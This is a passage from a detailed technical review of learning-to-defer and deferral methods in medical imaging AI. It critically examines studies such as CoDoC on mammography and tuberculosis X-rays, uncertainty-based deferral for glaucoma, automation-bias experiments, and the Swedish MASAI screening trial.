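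Their alternative, called one-vs-all, makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each diagnosis and one more for whether the clinician will be right. Each prediction has its own loss, and each estimate stays between 0 and 1. On the photographs, this reduced the average gap between estimated and actual expert accuracy from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points (after the researchers capped the impossible estimates at 100%). The estimates were also much better on 10,015 images of skin lesions, again with a simulated expert, and overall accuracy did not fall. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma et al., 2023) showed that when there are several clinicians to choose from, errors in the accuracy estimate for one spread to the estimates for the others under the older surrogate but not under one-vs-all, although it found trade-offs between the two in practice.

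### Leaving the diagnostic model fixed

All of these methods train the diagnostic AI and the router together, but hospitals usually buy the AI as a finished product and can't retrain it. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the training into two stages. The first stage trains the AI in the ordinary way, and the second trains only the router while the AI stays fixed.

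The second-stage loss again works like a vote. With one clinician, each training image counts as a vote for "AI" if the AI was right and a vote for "clinician" if the clinician was right. A penalty for consulting the clinician reduces the weight of the clinician's vote. The router learns which kinds of images tend to get more votes for the AI and which for the clinician. Mao and colleagues proved that if both stages are nearly right, the whole system is close to the best rule.

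This approach gives up specialisation, since the AI can't adapt to the clinician's weaknesses. It also has had little testing with people. Mao and colleagues used photographs of objects and house numbers, and their "experts" were larger neural networks. On the objects, a small network that was right 70.6% of the time reached 77.7% when it could defer to three larger ones for free, but only 72.4% once deferral had a cost. (CoDoC, a method designed for finished medical products, works with even less and learns its rule from the AI's score.)

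An even simpler method trains one more model to predict when the clinician will be wrong, and defers whenever the AI's estimated chance of error is higher than the clinician's. Mozannar and colleagues compared it with the surrogates on about 4,000 chest X-rays, using one radiologist's reading of each image as the clinician's answer. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), the simple comparison was right 97.8% of the time and their new surrogate 97.6%. For airspace opacity, the figures were 90.5% and 91.3%. The test sets had about 800 images, so the larger gap is six or seven images. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the simple comparison first, which seems right for a hospital with a fixed AI and a modest set of readings.

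### Choosing whether the clinician sees the AI's answer

The methods so far choose between the AI and an unaided clinician. In a 2026 paper using the public readings from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Sun and colleagues added a third option, in which the router defers to a clinician and also shows them the AI's answer. This is the most direct attempt to learn routing that would protect patients from bad AI advice, because such a router could withhold the advice where it does harm.

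The dataset has 324 chest X-rays, and the AI gave predictions for 14 findings that the radiologists also assessed. Different radiologists had read different images, which left too little data to train a router for each person, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into an unaided "clinician" and an assisted one. They kept the AI fixed and tried four kinds of router with various inputs: the name of the finding, the AI's answer, the clinician's answer and features of the image. Two were built from decision trees. The third was a small neural network trained to predict directly whether each reader would be right, and the fourth used a loss based on that of Mao and colleagues. They trained and tested each router on 20 random splits of the data.

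The table shows the best accuracy for each approach, on this dataset (Collab-CXR) and on two larger ones.

| Dataset | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | Classic deferral | Deferral with the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

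On Collab-CXR, the new version made about a third as many errors as the best baseline while deferring 38.2% of cases. Classic deferral did no better than the AI alone. If these results reflected the routing of individual patients, they would be the best evidence so far that a router can identify when to show AI advice.

The routers probably don't distinguish between individual X-rays with the same possible finding. The small neural network reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding. A router with only that input is equivalent to a table with 14 rows, one for each finding. It might send every possible fracture to one reader and every possible enlarged heart to another. Adding the AI's answer didn't improve the result, and adding image features made it worse or no better. Even the clinician's own answer, which no real router would have in advance, didn't help. A hospital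 could check such a table by eye and use it to withhold the AI's advice on findings where the advice usually misleads people. But the table can't identify the particular X-rays that the AI has misread, which is where its advice does the most harm.

It also wouldn't save much reading. The paper counts deferrals per finding, and 38.2% of 14 findings is about five. If the router sends the same five to a clinician each time, a clinician still has to open every X-ray.

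The size of the gain is also puzzling. Sun and colleagues built their two simulated datasets to resemble Collab-CXR, and in those the assisted clinician's accuracy lay between the AI's and the unaided clinician's in all but 7–14% of comparisons. When the assisted clinician is in the middle on a finding, a fixed table does better by choosing one of the other two options. If the real data follow the same pattern, the third option can improve the table on only one or two findings out of 14. Accuracy on two findings would have to rise by nearly 40 points each to produce the whole 5.5-point lead over classic deferral. More likely, the classic router did not learn a good table from the two options it had. (Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that it learned accidents of the training data.) In that case the comparison doesn't show how much the third option adds. The difference in accuracy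 between the best fixed table with two options and the best with three would measure that.

Another difficulty is that averaging several radiologists cancels some of their individual errors, but a deferred case in a hospital normally goes to one person. The pooled clinician scored 91.9%, while unaided radiologists scored 90.1% in Martin's analysis of the same dataset, which covered a slightly different set of findings. The paper also reports only accuracy. When a finding is rare, a reader who never reports it will still be right in most cases, so sensitivity could fall without changing accuracy much.

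The two larger datasets provide less support than the table suggests. They contain real unaided readings but none made with AI help. Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI's answers and the assisted clinician's by randomly flipping some of the correct answers, at a rate that depended on the finding. Errors generated this way rarely coincide. With independent error rates of 9.0% for the AI and 9.8% for the clinician, as on CheXpert, both would be wrong on fewer than 1% of cases, so a router could avoid many errors by choosing between them. Real clinicians and AI systems often fail on the same faint or ambiguous images, where choosing between them doesn't help.

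Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real human readings. Mozannar and colleagues' chest X-ray test came three years earlier, so the new part is the third option. Sun and colleagues also found, in agreement with that earlier test, that simpler training did better than the theoretically grounded loss, as it often does on small datasets. The router trained with that loss reached at most 94.4% on Collab-CXR, and with image features it fell to about 92%, the same as the AI alone.

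### Using the AI's uncertainty instead

If a learned router adds so little, a hospital might go back to Chow's idea and defer whenever the AI is unsure. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared the two approaches in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, using 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They tested five estimates of uncertainty and two learned methods, one trained in a single stage and the other in two.

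The simplest estimate uses the network's own probability and treats answers near 50% as uncertain. The other four run ten slightly different versions of the network and measure how much their answers vary. One of these, an ensemble, trains each version separately. Another, SWAG, trains the network once and then samples versions close to the point where training settled.

A good deferral method should defer the images that the AI would get wrong, so accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it defers more. Accuracy did rise with SWAG and two of the other uncertainty estimates. With the two learned methods, it rose at first, then fell after one had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. Small changes in the cost setting also caused large changes in how many images the learned methods deferred, and each new setting required retraining. The two-stage method had learned a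 shortcut, deferring mostly images with glaucoma whether or not the AI would have got them right.

All the uncertainty estimation methods were overconfident, with most estimates close to zero, and a small change in the cutoff could suddenly defer every image. With one of them, Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell steadily as it deferred more images.

Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test photographs or added noise, to imitate images unlike those in training. Blurring made little difference. With noise, the two-stage method consistently deferred the wrong images, and only SWAG and one other uncertainty method still worked properly. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, none of the models diagnosed glaucoma acceptably, so there was no point in comparing their deferrals. This may be the most important result for a hospital, because a deferral rule can't make up for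 an AI that doesn't work on the hospital's own equipment.

This study is weaker evidence against learning to defer than it seems. Neither learned method received any clinician's answers, and both applied the same penalty for deferring on every image. They were therefore learning to reject in Chow's sense and could not learn where a clinician does better. The study also covers only one disease and two learned methods.

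Mozannar and colleagues' chest X-ray test includes radiologists' answers. Deferring based on the AI's confidence alone gave 97.2% accuracy for pneumothorax and 89.9% for airspace opacity. Both figures are 0.6 points, or about five images in 800, below those from a simple comparison of the AI's and the clinician's chances of error. Knowing the clinician's weaknesses should matter more where they differ sharply from the AI's.

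### Getting clinicians' answers to learn from

Learning to defer requires an image, the true diagnosis and a clinician's reading for every training case. Hospitals have plenty of images, but the diagnoses and readings are expensive to collect, and each diagnosis must be established independently of the reading. If a radiologist's reading helped to decide the "true" diagnosis, that radiologist will look more accurate than they are, and the router will defer too often.

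Most researchers have simulated the clinician. Madras and colleagues said that real decisions were hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in their chest X-ray experiment, and Verma and Nalisnick simulated a dermatologist with a neural network that also received facts such as the patient's age. More recently, in *DeferredSeg*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a system to hand over the difficult parts of a medical image, and tested it with both synthetic expert outlines and outlines that clinicians had drawn earlier.

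Simulated experts are useful for checking that a method works at all, but they are a poor guide to how much it would help in a clinic, because their errors follow a pattern the researchers chose. A router can easily learn that an expert is right 75% of the time on five kinds of object and guesses on the other five. It is much harder to learn that a radiologist is slightly worse at the end of a shift, or on one kind of faint shadow, and the router may need hundreds of readings of each kind of case to distinguish a real weakness from chance.

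Choosing which cases clinicians read can reduce the cost. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) designed methods that collect an expert's answers only on selected cases, to learn an accurate deferral system from as few answers as possible. A hospital could combine these methods with the three-way comparison described earlier, which already produces the kind of readings they need.

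Readings collected before routing begins may also become outdated. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people classified galaxies less accurately when most of the deferred images were of one type, so a router can change the error rates it learned from. Once the AI decides some cases alone, clinicians also stop reading them. To keep the router up to date, a hospital would have to send a random sample of those cases to clinicians as well.

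## Adding a deferral rule to a finished diagnostic AI

Regulation and intellectual property rights often prevent a hospital from retraining the diagnostic AI it buys, so the hospital can work only with the AI's output, typically a score for each image. The two-stage method of Mao and colleagues works with a fixed AI, but its router must learn from the images. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) never uses the images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe it as a wrapper around an existing AI. Most of them worked at Google or DeepMind. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in 2023.

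CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score (between 0 and 1), the decision clinicians reached without the AI, and the confirmed diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. A screening programme already has the last two in its records, so the main new work is running the AI on old images. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that hospital staff with no background in machine learning should be able to run the system on one computer.

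When a new image arrives, CoDoC checks whether the AI's score for it falls in a range where clinicians have done better than the AI. If it does, clinicians read the image as usual, without AI help. Otherwise the AI's answer stands and nobody reads the image. Bad advice from the AI therefore can't mislead clinicians, but they also can't catch its mistakes in the images they don't read.

### From past decisions to a rule

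CoDoC first sorts the past cases into four groups, based on whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician flagged or cleared them. For each group, it estimates how common each score is and smooths the estimates into a curve.

It then works out what deferring would change at each score. If the AI would clear a patient, deferring makes a difference only when the clinician would flag that patient. This raises sensitivity if the patient has the disease and lowers specificity if not. A weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. Dvijotham and colleagues call the weighted difference the advantage function. For scores at which the AI clears the patient, it amounts to:

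advantage = λ × (share of all diseased patients who get this score and whom the clinician flags) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who get this score and whom the clinician flags)

For scores at which the AI flags the patient, deferring matters only when the clinician would clear them, so the gain is in specificity and the loss in sensitivity:

advantage = (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who get this score and whom the clinician clears) − λ × (share of all diseased patients who get this score and whom the clinician clears)

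CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is above zero. If the four curves are accurate, no other rule that uses only the score can do better for the chosen weight.

Suppose the invented screening cohort were ten times larger, with 600 cancers among 100,000 women. The AI recalls women who score 0.5 or more, and 2,000 women score between 0.3 and 0.4.

| Scores from 0.3 to 0.4 | Clinician flagged | Clinician cleared | Total |
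|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| No cancer | 160 | 1,810 | 1,970 |

The AI alone would clear all 2,000 women and miss 30 cancers. If these women were deferred to clinicians, the clinicians would find 18 of those cancers, raising sensitivity by 3 percentage points (18 of 600), but would also recall 160 healthy women, lowering specificity by 0.16 points (160 of 99,400). With λ at 0.5, the advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.16, or about 1.4 points, so CoDoC would defer.

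A weight of 0.5 treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 166 needless recalls, because one point of sensitivity is 6 women here and one point of specificity is 994. A programme that considers a missed cancer as bad as 20 needless recalls should set λ to about 0.11. It would still defer this band, because deferring is worthwhile whenever a missed cancer counts for more than about 9 needless recalls. The calculation ignores the time needed to read 2,000 mammograms, although Dvijotham and colleagues say that CoDoC can include a penalty for deferring.

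These rules usually leave cases with very low or very high scores to the AI and send cases with scores in between to clinicians. As a result, clinicians usually don't see the cancers that the AI confidently misses. Suppose the lowest band in the example has 50,000 women and 10 cancers, and clinicians would flag 5 of the cancers and 1,500 healthy women. Sending this band to clinicians would cause 300 needless recalls for each cancer found, so even a programme with λ at 0.5 would leave the band to the AI.

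### Choosing among cutoffs that look equally good

A simpler method is to try many pairs of cutoffs on past cases and keep the pair that works best. Dvijotham and colleagues call this threshold search, and Leibig and colleagues had already applied it to German mammograms. Its weakness is that two pairs can perform differently only on past cases where the AI and the clinician disagreed. Few of those cases are cancers, so many pairs may perform equally well.

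Suppose there are only seven such cases. The clinician was right about the ones with scores of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.52, and the AI was right about the ones with scores of 0.12, 0.20, 0.74 and 0.90. The best rule defers the first three to the clinician and leaves the other four to the AI. Its lower cutoff could be 0.21 or 0.30, and its upper cutoff could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.73. All these versions give the same results on the past cases, but they would treat new patients differently. Thousands of women may score between 0.21 and 0.30, and the lower cutoff determines whether a clinician reads their mammograms.

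Smoothing (here, kernel density estimation) replaces each case with a small bell-shaped curve centred on its score, so that a case at 0.31 also counts as slightly weaker evidence about a score of 0.28. Adding the curves for the clinician's three cases and subtracting those for the AI's four gives a line that is above zero where deferring looks better. If all seven cases count equally and the curves are fairly narrow, the line crosses zero at about 0.25 and 0.63, which become the cutoffs.

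The result depends on the width of the curves. Very wide curves would blur real differences between scores, so CoDoC tries several widths and keeps the one that works best on a separate set of cases. Smoothing breaks the tie for women who score 0.25 by assuming that cases with similar scores behave alike, without adding any information about those women. This assumption is reasonable but may not hold after a software update changes how the AI assigns scores.

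The choice between threshold search and smoothing hardly matters when there is plenty of data. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results on their large British and Bangladeshi datasets. Smoothing did better on mammograms from NYU Langone Health in New York, where they had only 26 cancers from which to learn the rule.

Dvijotham and Cemgil say that a few hundred examples are typically enough to train CoDoC. A hospital should count the cancers among those examples rather than the images. At the cancer rate in the invented cohort, 300 mammograms would include about two cancers, far too few to estimate how the scores of missed and detected cancers differ. The 2022 paper reports an improvement at a new American site after training on 40 cases. Forty ordinary mammograms from that site would include less than one cancer on average, so the researchers presumably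 selected the cases to include more cancers.

### Results on British and American mammograms

The main British test used the mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The researchers trained and adjusted the rule on 60,755 other cases, including 1,198 cancers. Compared with double reading and arbitration, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

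The workload fell from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. Since deferred women still got the full double reading, about two-thirds of the women would have had no human reader. This reduction is much larger than in schemes that only replace the second reader, but the programme has to let software clear or recall women by itself.

The 2022 version of the paper gives these sensitivities and specificities:

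| Test | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC, set for sensitivity | CoDoC, set for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US community centre, deferring to one reader | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 56.9% / 87.5% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
| NYU Langone, deferring to one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | – | 96.7% / 90.9% |

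(The British specificities in this table imply a fall in false positives of about 20%, a little less than the headline figure.)

When CoDoC is set for specificity, it improves on double reading in both sensitivity and specificity. Other comparisons in the paper depend on a generous definition of "non-inferior", which allows a result to be worse by up to 5 percentage points. In the British test, 5 points of specificity is about 1,270 healthy women, more than the roughly 990 whom double reading recalled. When set for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than double reading and recalled about 250 more healthy women. Programmes should be aware of this trade-off, though many would accept it.

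The same problem affects the most striking claim about labour. Dvijotham and colleagues also simulated deferring to a single reader, and describe the result as more accurate than double reading while requiring only 15% of one reader's workload. Sensitivity was 64.4% and specificity was 96.5%, so this approach found about 13 fewer cancers and recalled about 100 fewer healthy women than double reading.

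The American community centre was a harder test, because the diagnostic AI had not been trained on its patients. The researchers fitted the deferral rule on 8,783 examinations, including 139 cancers, and tested it on another 8,981, including 174 cancers. CoDoC needed about half as many human readings as the usual single-reader system. When set to favour sensitivity, it found about 12 more cancers than the radiologists did, although the gain in sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points.

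At NYU Langone, researchers tested CoDoC with an AI from different developers. They used 7,074 examinations to fit the rule and another 7,074 to test it. The test half had only about 30 cancers, so 96.7% corresponds to 29 of them. The comparison also favours the radiologists. A woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days, and doctors mostly order biopsies for women whose images a radiologist has found suspicious. A cancer that the radiologist missed and the AI flagged could therefore count as a false alarm by the AI. This probably explains much of the gap between the radiologists' sensitivity at NYU Langone and the 50–68% in the other two tests, and it would make a deferral rule fitted to these data rely on clinicians too much.

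In the British data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not learned from. The average gains were 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. This may reassure hospitals worried that a rule learned from one group of readers won't suit another. CoDoC also deferred to clinicians more often for women over 70, for whom the AI did worse, although it wasn't given their ages.

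### Tuberculosis X-rays in Bangladesh

The tuberculosis evaluation was about whether the AI or a clinician should decide if a person needs an Xpert test, which looks for the genetic material of tuberculosis bacteria in sputum. A chest X-ray can rule out many people before that test. The data came from 23,954 people aged 15 or over who attended three screening centres in Dhaka between 2014 and 2016. All of them had both an X-ray and an Xpert test, so the reference diagnosis did not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. Three radiologists and five commercial AI products had read the images independently. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a rule for each product on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

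The original evaluation of the products, *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis* (2020), found that all five did significantly better than the radiologists. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. The CoDoC paper identifies the manufacturers only by number, so a hospital can't tell which result belongs to the product it uses.

| Manufacturer | AI alone: sensitivity / specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity / specificity | Did deferral improve on the AI? |
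|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% | Yes |
| 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.3% / 64.2% | Yes |
| 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% | Yes |
| 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 90.6% / 70.8% | No |
| 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% | No |

For the first three products, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% at the same false-negative rate, even though the radiologists were less accurate overall than the AI. Less accurate readers can still help if they do better than the AI on cases in one range of its scores.

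To achieve this gain, radiologists had to read about 34% of the X-rays for manufacturer 1, 27% for manufacturer 2 and 26% for manufacturer 3. Very roughly, that is 13, 16 and 5 readings, respectively, for each unnecessary Xpert test avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the local cost of a reading and a test. A radiologist may also notice a lung tumour or another disease that the tuberculosis software doesn't detect, and these ratios don't include that benefit.

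For manufacturers 4 and 5, deferral raised specificity but lowered sensitivity by a point or more. A clinic could get much the same trade-off without a radiologist by raising the AI's own cutoff. Judging a deferral rule therefore requires comparing it with the AI alone at a cutoff that gives the same sensitivity, and in that comparison deferral added nothing for these two products.

### Testing whether any score-based rule could help

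A deferral rule might fail because it is too simple or because it learned from too few cases. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether either had happened with manufacturers 4 and 5 by letting the rule use up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitting it directly to the test cases.

Fitting a rule to the cases used to judge it normally overstates its performance, because the rule can exploit accidents in those cases. Here it is useful because it puts a ceiling on how well a deferral rule could do. If the best rule chosen with full knowledge of the answers barely beats the AI, a rule chosen without them won't do better. For manufacturers 4 and 5, the ceiling was very close to the AI's own performance. For the other three, it was visibly higher, and CoDoC had achieved some of the possible improvement.

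This is one of the most useful results in the paper, because a hospital can run the same check before it changes anything:

1. Run the AI on past cases that have a confirmed diagnosis and a clinician's decision made without AI.
2. Choose the weight between sensitivity and specificity.
3. Fit the best rule with up to ten deferral ranges, using all the cases.
4. Compare it with the AI alone and the clinicians alone at matching sensitivity.

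If the gap is negligible, the hospital can abandon score-based deferral for that AI and those clinicians. A large gap is weaker evidence, because it can arise by chance. Suppose the AI and the clinicians disagree on 40 cases and each side is right about half the time, whatever the score, so deferral cannot help. If the cases are split by score into ten ranges of four, and the rule picks whichever side did better in each range, it will still appear to gain 7 or 8 right answers on average. A hospital that finds a gap should therefore fit the rule on half of its cases and test it on the other half. The gain it can expect probably lies between that result and the ceiling.

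The ceiling applies only to rules that use the score alone. The 2020 evaluation found that all five products did worse on older people and on people who had previously had tuberculosis. A rule that also used age or medical history might find cases worth deferring even with the two strongest products, and the check can't rule that out.

A hospital would also have to repeat the check for the version it buys. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) tested seven tuberculosis algorithms on patients from seven countries, and notes that independent assessment of current products is needed to guide their use. If the AI improves while the radiologists stay the same, more products will probably resemble those of manufacturers 4 and 5.

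### How clinicians behave when a case is deferred

All of CoDoC's results come from simulations with old data. When the rule deferred a case, the researchers looked up what the clinician had decided years earlier. This assumes that clinicians would decide the same way if the AI had already handled most of the other cases and passed this one to them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a similar assumption with 259 American clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction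 and a few right ones, and instead displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

On the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or otherwise due to be hidden, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Missed conditions (false negatives) | Unneeded treatments (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

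Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra false positives but not the extra false negatives. Clinicians still undertreated these patients, even though they had just confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still shown drew attention to other diagnoses. The difference in accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in false negatives was.

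A change of this size could reverse CoDoC's British result. If a quarter of the 414 cancers were among the deferred women, and readers' miss rate for those cancers were 11 percentage points higher than the historical readers' rate, they would miss about 11 more cancers. CoDoC's sensitivity would fall from 68.3% to about 65.5%, below that of double reading.

Screening might well be different, because CoDoC doesn't show the reader any AI output for a deferred mammogram, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians usually saw predictions for the patient's other conditions. Readers may also work out that deferred mammograms are more suspicious than average, and recall more women as a result. That would raise sensitivity and cancel some of the reduction in false positives. Old data can't show which effect would be larger.

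### Work since 2023

Dvijotham and Cemgil described the research as purely theoretical when they announced it, and no prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have followed by late 2026. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models that read brain scans, points out that such deferral methods learn from data similar to the data they will be used on. A trial would show what happens when clinical data begin to differ from the data CoDoC learned from.

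*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes Google's more recent work in British screening, which instead uses AI as the second of two readers and has people settle disagreements. As part of that work, Kelly and colleagues did a trial run in London and found that current cases differed from the historical ones, so a deferral rule fitted to the historical scores could have sent the wrong women to readers.

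In a separate experiment, 22 readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 old cases. They overruled the AI on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged, most of which had originally been found only between screenings or at the next one. CoDoC is meant for this kind of disagreement, since it uses past results to decide whose answer to use. If the AI had given the 93 cancers high scores, a CoDoC rule might have recalled the women without consulting a panel. But it would also have recalled every healthy woman with a similar score, whereas the panels filtered out many false alarms.

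EDITH, the largest British trial under way, will not test learned deferral either. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, with enrolment due to start in May 2026. One group will have standard double reading, and another will have AI in place of the second reader. In the third group, mammograms the AI scores as low-risk will go to one reader and high-risk ones to two, and readers will know the AI's decision. At least one person will read every mammogram.

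## Sending low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two

EDITH's third group resembles a scheme already tested in Sweden, in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). MASAI is unusually good evidence on routing because the researchers randomly assigned how each mammogram in ordinary screening would be read, then counted the cancers that appeared over the next two years. The AI set the number of radiologists who read each mammogram, but never decided a case itself. It also showed the radiologists its scores and marks, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from routing.

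### The reading procedure

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Transpara, a commercial AI product, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The settings were meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each level.

| Score | Readers | What the readers could see |
|---|---|---|
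| 1 to 7 (low) | One | The score |
| 8 and 9 (intermediate) | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high) | Two | The score, then marks |
| Top 1% (9.8 or more) | Two | The score and a special flag, then marks |

The marks came with regional scores from 1 to 98. They were hidden at first, and radiologists had instructions to switch them on only after reading the images. The risk score, however, was already visible in the list of waiting cases. A radiologist therefore took the first look without marks but knowing how suspicious the AI considered the examination. (The researchers did this on purpose, and their reasons belong with the question of what readers should be told.)

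Radiologists made every decision. They could clear the woman, recall her, or refer her images to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. For the top 1%, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram and no AI analysed the images.

### Who knew what

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women attended screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Only 172 declined to take part, so the participants were nearly the full screening population. After each mammogram, the image archive randomly assigned the woman to one of the two groups. In 342 cases the AI software then failed, and those women had ordinary double reading. The researchers still counted them in the AI group, which is right for judging a scheme that will sometimes fail in use.

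The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die and read control cases on a 1 to 3 or AI cases on a 4 to 6. This kept the better readers from clustering in one group. It may also have narrowed the difference between the groups, if habits radiologists picked up from the AI carried over into their unaided reading.

The radiologists knew which group each woman was in because they could see the AI's output, but the women and the staff who took the images did not. Two of the investigators were among the readers, and one of them knew the interim results while the trial was still enrolling women. A radiologist who hoped the AI would succeed might have looked harder at the mammograms in the AI group. Pathology reports confirmed the cancers, so this bias could not have added false ones, but it could have affected which women were recalled.

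### More cancers from fewer readings

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

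Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with a margin of error from 9% to 51%. The AI group also had 83 more recalls. The additional cancers account for 76 of these, so only 7 more healthy women were recalled. That number would have risen much more if radiologists had simply become more willing to recall women.

Recalls prompted by something on the image rose from 847 to 941, or about 11%, slightly more than chance would easily explain. Hernström and colleagues describe the rise in total recalls as not statistically significant, but that total includes women recalled because they reported symptoms, a decision the AI had little influence over. AI of this kind will probably increase recalls a little.

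Readings fell by 44.2%. Each of the 53,043 women had one reading. The women who scored 10 had another 3,800 readings between them, and those whose images the AI had not scored had another 368. Counting two more readings for each consensus meeting brings the total to 61,257, almost exactly the published figure. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from dropping the second reader for the 92% of women who scored below 10.

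The radiologists rejected many of the AI's strongest warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 examinations in the top group, or about 255 women. If they had recalled all 655, the recall rate would have risen from 2.1% to about 2.8%, mostly through false alarms. To judge whether they rejected the right warnings, we would need to know how many of the other 400 women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screen.

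An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found a 20% increase in cancer detection. The final figure was 29%, so the increase among the remaining 26,000 or so women must have been more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the AI and come to trust it more. That is plausible, but by a rough calculation, chance could also explain the difference between the two periods.

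### Did more cancers slip through?

A higher detection rate doesn't show that the scheme is safe, because the scheme could find many more slow-growing cancers while missing a few dangerous ones. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

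The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the scheme if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher (a non-inferiority margin of 20%), and it met that standard. The result does not show that the scheme reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

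Some news reports nevertheless described the ratio of 0.88 as a 12% reduction. That is the trial's best estimate, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Across the AI group, that is 11 fewer interval cancers, but the true effect could be anywhere from 37 fewer to 15 more. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have a good chance of confirming a real 12% reduction at these rates.

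The scheme also passed narrowly. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and a standard calculation from these counts reproduces the published confidence interval. With 84 instead of 82, the upper limit would have been 1.21 and the scheme would have failed. The trial would then have been inconclusive, because the estimate would still have favoured the AI group. The margin is a value judgement. The researchers decided beforehand that it would be enough to rule out an increase of more than 20%, or about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,043 women.

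### Where the higher sensitivity came from

The counts also reproduce the published sensitivities:

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 338 of 420, or 80.5% | 262 of 355, or 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

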